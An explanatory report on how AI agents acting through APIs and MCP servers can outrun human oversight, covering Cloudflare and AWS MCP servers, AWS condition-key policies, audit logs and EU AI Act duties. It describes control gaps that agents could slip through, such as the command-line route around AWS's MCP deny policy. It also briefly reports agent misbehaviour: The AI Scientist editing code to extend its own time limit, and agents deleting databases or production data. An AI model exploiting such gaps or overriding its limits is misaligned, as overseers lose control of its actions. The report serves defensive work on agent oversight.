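# Oversight gaps when AI agents have more powerful software interfaces than people

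## How agents and people reach the same software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions in other software. Companies connect agents to the systems that hold their customer records, run their servers and store their files. Employees use those systems through a human interface, which consists of the screens, forms and dashboards the vendor designed for people. An agent usually uses an agent interface, a set of commands the vendor designed for programs. Both interfaces give access to the same data, but they do not always allow the same actions or apply the same checks. This matters to anyone supervising an agent's work through the human interface.

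To correct a customer's address in Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, an employee searches for the customer, opens the account page, changes the city and presses Save. The page then shows the new address. Along the way, the employee sees the customer's name and old address, and has a chance to notice if it is the wrong customer.

A program can make the same change with one command. The example on Salesforce's developer page *Update a Record* contains a web address ending in the account's fifteen-character identifier, a secret string that proves who is calling, and a line of data that sets the billing city to San Francisco. If the change succeeds, the server returns a status code and no content. The exchange doesn't include the customer's name or the old city. A program with the wrong identifier would change the wrong customer's address and get the same empty reply. A programmer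 can have the program read the record before and after the change, but the command doesn't require it.

### The routes into a system

The command in that example belongs to an API, or application programming interface, which is a set of commands that other programs can send to a piece of software. Each address at which an API accepts commands is called an endpoint. A command line takes such instructions as typed text. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers one that covers the functions of its web console and can reach the public API of any AWS service. With a direct database connection, a program bypasses the application and sends queries, usually in the language SQL, to the database where the application keeps its records. This skips the checks in the application's code, though the database's own rules still apply.

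The newest route is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced by the AI company Anthropic that lets language models find and call outside tools. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's specification, includes an example of a tool that runs SQL on a Google database. It takes a region and a free-text query, so the same tool can look up one address or, if the account behind it has permission, delete a whole table. A supervisor can tell little from the tool's name about which is about to happen.

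Many MCP servers are a thin layer over an existing API. Engineers can convert a conventional web API into an MCP server with minimal effort and no change to the underlying service, according to *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), a study of how people work alongside agents. A language model can then use commands that the vendor originally published for programmers. Sometimes a single server covers an entire cloud platform, as at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare.

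Tools that change things make up a growing share of what agents use. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tracked 177,436 public MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or act on something outside the agent. The estimated share of use going to acting tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. These estimates are based on download counts, which don't show whether an agent ever called a tool, and they exclude companies' private tools.

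Stein attributes much of that rise to general-purpose tools, including ones that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Agents have also become good at working through screens. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared screen and API use on tasks from four competitions, with the same model and software operations each time. The scores were within four points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the agent using the screen scored higher in two of the four competitions. A company therefore no longer has to give its agent an API just to make it capable enough.

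Whether an agent uses an API or the screen affects how easily a person can oversee it. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, by Zhang, He and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), gives the example of booking a meeting. An agent with an API can do it in one call, and users typically see only the outcome. An agent on the screen opens the calendar, fills in the fields and clicks, so a person can follow each step and intervene. The researchers nevertheless consider APIs easier to secure, because an owner can put access controls and rate limits on each endpoint, whereas an agent on the screen may accidentally use a privileged or destructive control. Their comparison is conceptual and not based on an experiment, but it gives a reason not to assume that the screen is safer in every respect.

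### Credentials, accounts and logs

An API relies on a credential because it cannot observe who is making a request. The secret string in the Salesforce command is a bearer token, a kind of credential that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the internet standard for these tokens. A token's scope, the set of actions and resources it permits, limits the damage a holder can do. Jones and Hardt intended the codes that express a scope for programs, not for display to end users, so a company that wants people to understand what they are granting has to describe the permission in other words.

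Programs often have their own accounts. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* defines a service account as one that an application, rather than a person, typically uses. Google Cloud's service accounts have no passwords, and nobody can use them to sign in through a browser. An agent may act under a service account or under the account of the employee who gave it the task.

That decision affects the audit log, the stored record of who did what in a system and when. Google's logs record the service account that made a change but not the application that was using the account. Google Cloud warns that if several applications share a service account, the owner may be unable to trace a change to the right application. Even an accurate log may not be enough for attribution, which means working out which person, agent and instruction an action came from.

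### Four differences between the interfaces

An agent interface can offer actions that no screen offers. Microsoft gives an example in its administrators' guide to PowerShell, a command-line tool for managing a company's email, file and meeting services. In Skype for Business Online, which Microsoft has since retired, meetings by default let anonymous users straight in, let attendees record, and made everyone from the organisation a presenter. The administrators' screen had no controls for these settings, but administrators could switch off all three with one command. In newer training material, Microsoft still tells administrators that the web consoles lack some configuration options.

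An API can also lack safeguards that the screen has. In ServiceNow, which companies use to track technical problems and requests, a customer can require closing notes before anyone closes a problem. If the customer sets this rule as a "UI policy", it applies only to data entered on the form in a browser. ServiceNow's *Data policy* gives the example of an outside program that updates problems through a web service and so bypasses the rule. Similarly, a contact form in Oracle's business applications can require an email address, but Oracle's *Define Required, Updatable, and Hidden Properties for Fields* warns that this enforcement "may or may not be in place" when a web service creates the contact. ServiceNow customers can close the gap by setting the rule as a data policy instead, which by default covers the main API as well as the form.

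Some changes also don't appear on any screen, so a supervisor who looks for them there won't find them. In Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, an administrator can use PowerShell to inspect the permissions on a single calendar inside a mailbox, but according to Microsoft, the web console shows permissions only for the mailbox as a whole. If an agent gave the wrong colleague access to an executive's calendar, an administrator who checked the mailbox in the console would not see the mistake. Audit records can be missing from the console too. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, people can read most of Google's audit logs in its web console, but they can read the billing ones only through the command line or the API.

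The last difference is speed and volume. Microsoft gives the example of removing one person from several hundred SharePoint sites, the shared websites where teams keep documents. Doing this on screen takes six steps per site and hours in total, while a one-line command takes a few minutes. The command tries every site and returns harmless errors for those the person never had access to. Someone working by hand would see each site's member list before removing the name, but someone using the command may not look at any list until the command has finished. Microsoft slows down very large requests, and the MCP specification requires servers to limit how often an agent can call their tools. But a limit that keeps a server from overloading can still allow changes much faster than a person can read.

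Microsoft's examples all concern human administrators, and the company recommends PowerShell to them for the powers just described. The gap between what commands and screens can do is therefore older than agents, and a skilled person can use either. Agents change who picks the command. A conventional script carries out steps that its author fixed in advance, whereas MCP's designers describe its tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself, based on the user's request and its own reading of the context.

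### Three parts of oversight

People can oversee an action by reviewing it before it happens, checking the record it leaves, and correcting any mistakes afterwards.

Review before an action usually takes the form of an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse what the agent is about to do. A system can also hold a staged change, which it prepares and displays but which has no effect until someone applies it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications show the inputs before sending them. It leaves the design of the interaction to whoever builds the application. If an agent had proposed the address change above, a prompt with the raw command would have shown the reviewer only a fifteen-character identifier and a city. The reviewer could have judged the change more easily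 from a prompt with the customer's name, the old city and the new one.

The record is the audit log and anything else that helps with attribution. For the address, a useful entry would contain the account, the time, the field and its previous value, and ideally the instruction that started the agent. Systems vary in how much of this they keep and whether they keep it by default. Google Cloud always logs changes to the configuration of a customer's resources, but for most services it logs access to the data inside them only after the customer turns that on.

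Correction means undoing a change or repairing its effects. A rollback returns a system to an earlier state. A soft delete hides data immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period, during which someone can restore it. Both depend on a person noticing in time and on the old state still existing somewhere. The Salesforce command, for example, overwrites the city and returns an empty reply, which doesn't include the old value. Recreating something doesn't always restore it either. If a Google Cloud customer deletes a service account and creates another with the same name, the new one has a different identity and none of the old permissions, so Google Cloud advises customers to disable an unused account for a while before deleting it. Some actions, such as a payment or an email to a stranger, may be impossible to roll back.

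One safeguard can partly replace another. A company could sensibly let an agent edit addresses without approval if the log keeps every old value and any employee can restore it, but doing the same with bank transfers would be rash.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence about how well oversight works support different conclusions. An argument can show how a powerful interface might weaken review, but not how often that happens. Product documentation is good evidence of what a vendor built and which settings it chose as defaults, but it goes out of date quickly and shows little about how customers have set up their own systems.

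Case reports, such as accounts of an agent deleting a database at the hosting company Railway, show that a failure can occur outside a laboratory, and often show the order in which things went wrong. They don't show how often failures happen, because people don't write reports when an agent works as intended. Their writers also often have a customer, a product or a reputation to protect.

A technical test can hold the model and the task fixed and vary only the interface. This comes closest to isolating a cause, though the result may not carry over to messier systems. Studies of people can test whether a person would read the prompt or spot the error, but participants know they are being observed and seldom have their own company's data at stake. Trials of remedies show whether an undo function or a better preview helps on tasks the researchers chose, often with a remedy they built themselves.

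## The arguments: why a stronger agent interface might weaken oversight

People can approve, check or reverse an action only if they can see and understand it. That is the starting point of an argument about agents whose interface is more powerful than the one their supervisors use:

1. To oversee an action, a person has to know what the agent is about to change, what it has changed, or what was there before.
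2. Most employees get that knowledge from the human interface.
3. An agent interface can offer actions that the human interface doesn't show, skip checks that the human interface applies, and change records faster than anyone can read them.
4. Unless employees get another way to see those actions, the share of the agent's work that they can oversee falls.

The conclusion holds even if the agent is as accurate as before. Suppose an agent gets one change in a thousand wrong, and an employee reads 40 of its changes a day. If the agent makes 40 changes a day through a screen, the employee reads them all. Over 25 days the agent makes about one mistake, which the employee has a chance to catch. If it makes 4,000 changes a day through an API, it makes about 100 mistakes in that time, and the employee sees roughly one of them.

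The argument's weak point is its "unless" condition, which a company could meet by giving employees a readable summary of what the agent did, a filter that picks out unusual changes, or a way to restore any old value. It could also withhold the extra power by narrowing the scope of the agent's credential. The argument does not show that companies fail to do these things.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, divides oversight into knowledge of what a system can do, observation of what it is doing, control over its behaviour, and intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because people need to be able to tell when to step in. In the agents Passi and Singh have observed, builders concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable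 account of the agent's work. A product can therefore gain more ways to stop an agent without helping people judge when to use them.

### Whether screens show more than APIs

In a March 2025 conceptual comparison, Zhang and colleagues describe API use as "often hidden" and screen use as "visually traceable". Their comparison also suggests that the API is not always the more powerful interface. An API agent can use only the functions that developers have published, and mobile app developers often restrict outside access, whereas a screen agent can try anything visible. In other products the software interface can do more, as with the Exchange calendar permissions that administrators can inspect only in PowerShell.

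Screens also hide things. When an agent presses Save on a customer record, the page may show the new address but not the confirmation email the change triggered. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents in software, simulations and robotics, that the meaning of a click can depend on timing, window layout and hidden application state. An agent can change the wrong account and still leave the visible page looking correct. The step-by-step view helps only someone who is watching. An employee who starts a screen agent and goes to a meeting sees only the finished result, just as with an API.

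But API calls can leave an exact record. Zhu and Cai call APIs "the most legible action interface available to an agent". Each call names an operation and its inputs, so the service can check who is calling, reject malformed input and record the request. Zhang and colleagues were considering what a user sees while the agent works, so the two claims don't really conflict. An engineer could use an exact log of the Salesforce address change, but a sales manager would need a more readable version.

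Zhang and colleagues describe vendors that blur the distinction between APIs and screens by wrapping a series of screens in a single command. For example, an accounting program might offer one command that takes a start date and an end date and produces a report that normally requires several dialogue boxes. The software still works through the dialogue boxes, but nobody sees them. For agents that can use both routes, Zhu and Cai recommend applying the same rules and keeping the same records on each. Otherwise, an agent blocked by a restriction in the API could get around it through the screen.

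### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its human operator gets less practice and knows less about the current state of the process. The operator still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when skill and up-to-date knowledge matter most.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise agents are in the same position, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who hands a task to an agent stops practising it. While the agent works, the user has to follow its plan, judge each step as an expert would and answer its approval prompts, while still pursuing the goal the agent was meant to serve. After enough prompts the user stops reading them closely, which is called approval fatigue.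 By the time the agent proposes something dangerous, the user may have neither the skill nor the attention to notice.

It is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Some of it is developers' own accounts of losing concentration while supervising coding agents. A more relevant finding is that experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but that task is very different from approving a database command. Experiments on attention and error detection among people who oversee agents are a better test of the paper's argument.

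Bainbridge's irony applies to any automation, including an agent that works on screen, but an API may make it worse. An employee who has corrected addresses by hand for years knows what a normal record looks like, and keeps some of that knowledge after handing the job over. If the agent uses commands the employee never learned, the employee has no such knowledge to rely on. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the expertise to take over from it. They note that even experienced developers rely too much on an agent when it writes in a programming language new to them.

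Training could also make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems, and tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training may produce more such summaries, and users may scrutinise them even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't measure it in any deployed agent. The effect would matter most where the agent works through an API, because the user may see only the agent's summary.

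Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They partly accept the objection that better logs and explanations would solve the problem, but they worry that a tired reviewer won't read a better log either, and that a fluent but wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. They suggest, among other things, planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers catch them. Their reply is weaker against tools that reduce how much people have to read, such as a single view of all the changes in a batch, and they recommend those tools themselves.

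### From goal to plan to execution

An agent turns a user's goal into a plan and then carries out the plan. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does. Suppose a manager asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from a database. The agent might plan to merge all records with the same name, which is a doubtful reading of the goal, and then merge the wrong pair because it used the wrong identifier. If the manager had reviewed the plan, they might have noticed the doubtful reading, but they would not have seen the wrong identifier. Zhu and Cai observe that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a call, and that a person who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

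Passi and Singh found an example during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. Someone who checks an agent's work by looking at the finished record on a screen could miss this kind of mistake.

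Reviewing an agent's steps can take far longer than reviewing its result. In a study that Passi and Singh cite, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The answer consisted of two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages and their log ran to 7,230 words.

The biology laboratory had a much quicker check for another task, in which an agent had to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly moves its left and right front legs alternately, so the lead researcher plotted the position of both and looked for two lines rising and falling in turn. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check took seconds, though it could miss an error that shifted every label by one video frame. Passi and Singh recommend selective cues like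 this over exhaustive logs. A business equivalent might be a prompt showing how many records an agent is about to delete alongside how many it deleted last week.

Approval also has to come in time. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, Zhu and Cai write, the interaction is "notification rather than control". For example, if an agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor and then asks whether that was all right, the user can't undo the disclosure. If the agent had instead deleted a file on a system with soft delete, the user could still restore it.

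### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets standards for records and overseers, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, detect substantial modifications and monitor the system's operation. The article sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

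According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to override or reverse the output and stop the system in a safe state. A complete log of API calls might therefore satisfy the general wording of Article 12 but fall short of Article 14 if the overseer couldn't interpret it.

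Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties too. These include competent human oversight and keeping logs for at least six months, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider these duties thin. A provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the customer, but in their reading the Act doesn't clearly require the customer to implement the specified measures. They also doubt that Article 14 suits agents, because it assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse it. An agent may work too fast to follow, and some of its actions may leave no safe state to return to.

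Many agents will fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent has to meet the high-risk rules only if it qualifies as a high-risk system. That depends on its intended use. The high-risk category covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as well as AI in some products already subject to EU safety law. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, but one that corrects addresses in a sales database probably would not, even if its credential allowed it to delete the whole database.

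General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed that date (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (Council of the EU, *Timeline*).

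### The objection that this is ordinary access control

A sceptical engineer would say that none of this is new. APIs have always been more powerful than screens, and people can use them too, or hire someone who can. Scripts were deleting the wrong data in seconds long before language models were connected to databases. Engineers who investigated such accidents concluded that the script had too much access and that the company needed backups and a separate test system, not that APIs undermine human oversight. An agent can't delete a database unless its credential permits it, so when one does, the fault lies with whoever issued the credential. Amazon similarly blamed user error for trouble involving one of its own AI tools.

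The objection also draws support from Zhang and colleagues, who consider APIs easier to secure than screens, and from software development, where people can oversee programmatic work well. Coding agents work largely through files and commands. Version control, which keeps successive versions of the code, lets a reviewer see exactly what an agent changed and often undo it, while automated tests check how the code behaves. Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent with these tools may be easier to verify than a more capable agent that clicks through an account. They caution that tests cover only some of what the software should do, and that tests written by the agent can be based on the same mistaken assumptions as its code. Still, the sceptic can fairly ask why customer records shouldn't get the same kind of review.

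The reply is that an agent chooses its actions at run time, so nobody can read them beforehand or test them on a copy of the data, as an engineer can with a script. Passi and Singh describe this as the difference between delegating action and delegating discretion, meaning the judgment of how to do the task. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. Its developers put a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system should have tried to make them run faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit, which a conventional script would not have done on its own.

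An agent's discretion makes its permissions harder to set. Someone writing a script knows what access it needs, but an administrator setting up an agent has to allow for whatever the agent might reasonably do. Zhu and Cai warn that a series of calls can add up to a forbidden result even if each call is within the rules. For example, an agent might have permission to read salary records and send email, though no one meant it to email the salaries.

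Many of the people responsible for agents also can't read the calls. A manager who relied on a script could usually ask the programmer who wrote it, but an agent's user may have nobody to ask. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because the agent asks permission before taking consequential actions. Passi and Singh quote this as an example of a company presenting the user as the safeguard. A user who can't read an API call can be a safeguard only if the software describes the call accurately in ordinary language. None of these works estimates how many overseers can't read the calls, so "many" is an inference from the products' intended users.

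Scripts, like agents, can behave in ways their authors didn't foresee, and administrators sometimes run scripts they haven't read. Access control works the same way whether a person, a script or an agent makes the request. If an agent's credential permits it to change only the address fields of customer records, it can't delete a record, even if it plans badly.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether a company can set limits that tight and still get useful work from the agent. Zhu and Cai consider the instruction "Handle my travel", which doesn't set a spending limit, name acceptable airports or specify whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. Someone has to translate it into specific resources, permitted operations and limits on money and time. The sceptic is largely right where that is practical. But if the work requires a broad credential, access control will let harmful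 calls through along with useful ones, and the company will depend on someone being able to tell them apart.

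## What the documentation shows: cloud platforms

Narrow limits are especially hard to set on a cloud platform, where a single account can hold a company's servers, databases and websites. In 2026 Cloudflare and AWS each released an MCP server that lets an agent use nearly every command on its platform through a few tools. The companies' documents explain what those tools can do and how a customer can restrict them, but not which restrictions customers use or how often an agent has caused damage with them.

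### Cloudflare's two tools

A language model has to read a description of each tool before it can choose one, and it can take in only a limited number of text tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time. Cloudflare's API has more than 2,500 endpoints, and a server with one tool per endpoint would need about 1.17 million text tokens for the descriptions alone. Carey's *Code Mode*, Cloudflare's account of its server design, puts that above the limit of the most advanced models. Without the optional inputs, the descriptions would still take about 244,000, according to Cloudflare. The server that Cloudflare launched in February 2026 takes about 1,000.

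It does this with two tools, "search" and "execute". (Cloudflare has since added a third, which searches its documentation.) Both accept a short JavaScript program that the agent writes. With "search", the program goes through the catalogue of endpoints and returns the few that the agent needs. With "execute", the program sends commands to the API, checks the replies, and can chain many commands in one run.

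Carey gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "protect my origin from DDoS attacks", meaning floods of traffic intended to knock the company's server offline. After reading some documentation, the agent makes four tool calls:

1. It searches for firewall commands and gets a list of ten. Four of them read settings and six change them.
2. It searches again to find out at which stages of handling traffic a rule can apply.
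3. It uses "execute" to list the site's existing sets of rules, and finds that Cloudflare's standard protections are already there.
4. It uses "execute" again to fetch the details of two of those sets in a single run.

The published code stops before the agent changes anything, though Carey notes that the agent could also adjust the sensitivity of the rules in the same run. In either case, a supervisor would get a request to use "execute" and would have to read the program inside it to tell whether the agent was about to view the firewall's settings or weaken them. If each endpoint had its own tool, the tool's name could have made that clear, and a company could have required approval for only some tools.

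When a user connects the server to an account, Cloudflare asks which permissions to grant, and the agent's credential carries only those. A program that tries to change the firewall will fail if the user didn't grant that permission. But the user chooses once, before the agent has proposed anything, and a permission granted for a good change to one site's firewall may also allow a bad change to another's.

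The agent's programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no file system and, by default, no direct access to the internet. They never receive the credential, only a function that sends requests to Cloudflare for them. This protects the user's computer and makes the credential harder to steal, but it doesn't protect the Cloudflare account from commands that the credential permits.

### One approval for 40 changes

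The following example is an illustration, with an invented company and a simplified script. The company has 40 sites on Cloudflare, of which 37 are shops and three are login pages for staff. A security setting determines how readily Cloudflare challenges a visitor who looks suspicious. The shops have it on medium and the login pages on high. A manager asks an agent to reduce the number of security checks that shoppers see, and the agent calls "execute" with this script:

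```javascript
async () => {
  const sites = await cloudflare.request({
    method: "GET", path: "/zones", query: { per_page: 50 }
  });
  for (const site of sites.result) {
    await cloudflare.request({
      method: "PATCH",
      path: `/zones/${site.id}/settings/security_level`,
      body: { value: "low" }
    });
  }
  return sites.result.length + " sites updated";
}
```

The script fetches the list of sites, changes the setting on each one to low, and returns the message "40 sites updated". That takes 41 API calls, one to read the list and 40 to make the changes. The script also weakens the protection on the three staff login pages, which the manager didn't ask for.

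The table compares what a person would see when making the changes by hand, when approving the script, and when checking the log afterwards. It assumes that the console shows one site at a time and that the log has an entry for each change.

| | Console | Approval prompt for "execute" | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions or entries | 40 saves | 1 approval | 40 entries |
| Sites the person can identify | 40 | 0 | 40, if entries include the site's name |
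| Old settings visible | 40 | 0 | 40 or 0, depending on the log |
| When the person sees this | Before each change | Before the first change | After the last change |

Someone using the console would have opened each staff login site's page and seen that its setting was high. The approval prompt contains no site names, because the script doesn't fetch them until it runs, so even a careful reviewer would have to know or ask which sites the account contains.

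The mistake is also awkward to correct. The company needs to put 37 sites back to medium and three back to high, but the script never read the old values. Unless the log recorded them, someone has to find them elsewhere. If the 23rd change had failed and stopped the script, 22 sites would have the new setting and 18 would still have their old ones, and the agent might have received only an error message.

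For an engineer, one script may still be easier to review than 41 separate requests. Carey describes the code as "a compact plan", and an engineer could see in a few seconds that this loop covers every site and has no filter for shops. Forty-one prompts would probably have caused the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. But the manager who gave the instruction may not be able to read JavaScript, and the prompt contains no other description of the change.

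Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* recommends a better check to developers who build similar servers. One tool call from the agent can contain many calls to the underlying service, so developers should enforce permissions and any required approval where the server handles each of those calls. In the example, the server would then handle 40 separate changes, each with a site's identifier. It could request the manager's approval for each one, or look up the site names and old settings and request approval once, with a list. The second option takes more work to build because the server has to collect the changes before making any of them.

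A company can also put a gateway, a program that filters requests, between its agents and Cloudflare's server. The identity company SecureAuth offers a sample "read-only" policy for this purpose, which allows "search" and blocks "execute". The policy stops the agent from changing anything, but it also stops the agent from reading the firewall's current settings, because both require "execute". Filtering by tool name can't separate the two, so a company that wants an agent to inspect its firewall without changing it has to rely on the permissions in the credential.

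### The AWS MCP Server

AWS gives agents a larger set of commands in much the same way. It released its MCP server for general use on 6 May 2026, after a preview that began in late 2025. In the launch announcement, AWS says that one tool, "call_aws", can carry out any of more than 15,000 API operations (AWS, 2026), but in the user guide it says that the tool supports "most of" them (AWS, 2026). A second tool, "run_script", lets the agent write a Python program that runs on AWS's server, calls several APIs and combines the results. As at Cloudflare, the program runs in a sandbox, without access to the user's files.

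One call to "run_script" can therefore contain many changes, but the usage figures that AWS publishes count only how often agents call each tool. A script that changes 40 settings adds one to that count, the same as a script that reads a single file. The MCP server also limits each account in a region to a sustained rate of three requests a second, but this doesn't cap the number of operations in a script.

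The two companies differ in how they set the agent's permissions. On Cloudflare, the user chooses them when connecting. On AWS, the agent by default gets the permissions of the user's own credential. A user can sign in through a browser and approve the connection on a consent page, but AWS says this gives the agent no permissions beyond the user's own. That limit does little to restrict the agent of an administrator who has access to everything. Agents can also obtain a credential without a browser by using AWS credentials already on the machine, although a company can block that method.

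AWS warns in its security guidance that developers often let an agent use their own credentials. These tend to be broad because the developer is expected to recognise important data and leave it alone. An agent with the same credentials lacks that judgement and can make thousands of API calls in seconds. AWS gives the example of an agent that analyses storage costs, wrongly concludes that the company no longer uses certain production data, and deletes it to save money. It advises customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, whatever its task.

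### Giving the agent less power than the person

AWS also has a way to let a person do more than the person's agent, even when both use the same credential. Its MCP server attaches two labels to every request it forwards. When an agent tries to delete a file, for example, the server checks the person's credential and forwards the labeled request to the storage service. The storage service then allows or denies the deletion under rules that can take the labels into account.

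AWS calls the labels "condition keys". The first, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, is true for any request that comes through an MCP server run by AWS. The second, `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, contains the name of the server. AWS published sample policies for both keys in March 2026, including one that blocks all use of its MCP servers across an organisation.

AWS's sample policy for file storage allows reading and denies deletion through an MCP server, but it doesn't give the person permission to write. The adaptation below adds that permission. Its first statement lets the person list, read, save and delete files. Its second denies saving and deleting whenever the request comes through one of AWS's MCP servers. In AWS's permission system, a denial overrides a permission.

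```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "PersonCanReadAndWrite",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "s3:ListBucket", "s3:GetObject",
        "s3:PutObject", "s3:DeleteObject"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "AgentCanOnlyRead",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["s3:PutObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
      "Resource": "*",
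      "Condition": {
        "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

With this policy in place, the human interface is the more powerful one. An employee can delete a file in the console, but an agent that tries the same thing through the AWS MCP Server gets an error. However, the administrator has to list every operation the agent should be refused. If another policy lets the employee change who can see the files, the agent can do that too, because the second statement doesn't list it. Refusing everything except a list of reading operations would be safer.

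The more serious weakness is that an agent may have another way in. Coding agents such as Claude Code can usually run typed commands on the developer's computer, including those of the AWS command line. Such a command goes straight to AWS with the developer's credential and never passes through the MCP server, so it carries no label. AWS confirms that a policy like the one above won't stop an agent from deleting a file this way. The result depends on the route:

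| Who deletes a file, and how | Label on the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person, in the console | None | Allowed |
| An agent, through the AWS MCP Server | True | Refused |
| An agent, through the command line with the person's credential | None | Allowed |
| An agent, through an MCP server that the company runs itself | None | Allowed |

A company can close the gap in the last row by changing its own server to tag each session as an agent's and writing a policy that checks for the tag. This tag is weaker than AWS's labels, which a caller can't forge because AWS adds them itself. The company has to trust that nobody has altered the code that adds its tag.

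The command-line gap is harder to close because AWS's own materials support that route. AWS publishes "skills", which are packages of instructions for common tasks. According to the AWS user guide, agents without access to the MCP server can use these skills through the command line. AWS recommends a file of standing instructions for the agent to use the MCP server for API calls, but the model may not follow them.

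AWS suggests two firmer measures. A company can stop the agent from running typed commands, which is practical for an agent that only manages cloud services but would hamper one that also has to run a developer's tests. Or it can give the agent a separate, narrower role (AWS's term for a set of permissions that a person or program can take on), whose limits apply on every route. This is the ordinary access control that the sceptical engineer would recommend, and it works only if the developer sets the agent up with the narrower role. Putting the same limits on the developer's own role would restrict the developer too.

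Some older restrictions have also stopped working. During the preview, customers could block the MCP server, or just the tools that make changes, by denying permissions specific to the server. AWS later dropped those permissions and now warns that rules based on them "no longer have any effect". A customer who wrote such a rule during the preview and missed the change may believe that agents can only read, when they can do whatever their users can.

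### What the log records

AWS's audit log service, CloudTrail, can keep two kinds of entry for an agent's work. The first describes the agent's call to the MCP server. AWS says it includes the caller's identity, the tool and an exact copy of the inputs, which for "run_script" should mean the script itself. The second describes each operation the MCP server then carries out, such as reading a particular file. It identifies the person's role and records that the request came through the MCP server, so an administrator can separate the agent's actions from the person's. AWS's sample entries don't include the person's instruction to the agent.

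The second kind of entry may be missing. In its security guidance, AWS classes operations that come through an MCP server as "data events", which CloudTrail records only if the customer has turned on that type of logging. But the AWS announcement says CloudTrail captures all API calls "for a complete record", so a company that relied on it could find after an accident that it has no entry for the deletion itself. Even a full log takes some work to read, because CloudTrail doesn't store its entries in chronological order.

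Google Cloud's logs have a similar gap because they omit most data access by default. Google Cloud's logging documentation and Microsoft's PowerShell guides cover programs and administrators in general. They don't show whether Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure has an equivalent of AWS's condition keys.

When an agent uses the AWS command line, its log entries look like the engineer's, so attribution has the same problem as permissions. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, proposes a way to tell them apart. When a coding agent starts another program, it usually passes along some information about itself, such as the session identifier that Claude Code passes. The company's sign-in service could add this information to the engineer's credential, and a recent AWS feature would then copy it into the CloudTrail log. An investigator could trace a deleted file to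 a session and, if the company kept the conversation, to the instruction that led to the deletion.

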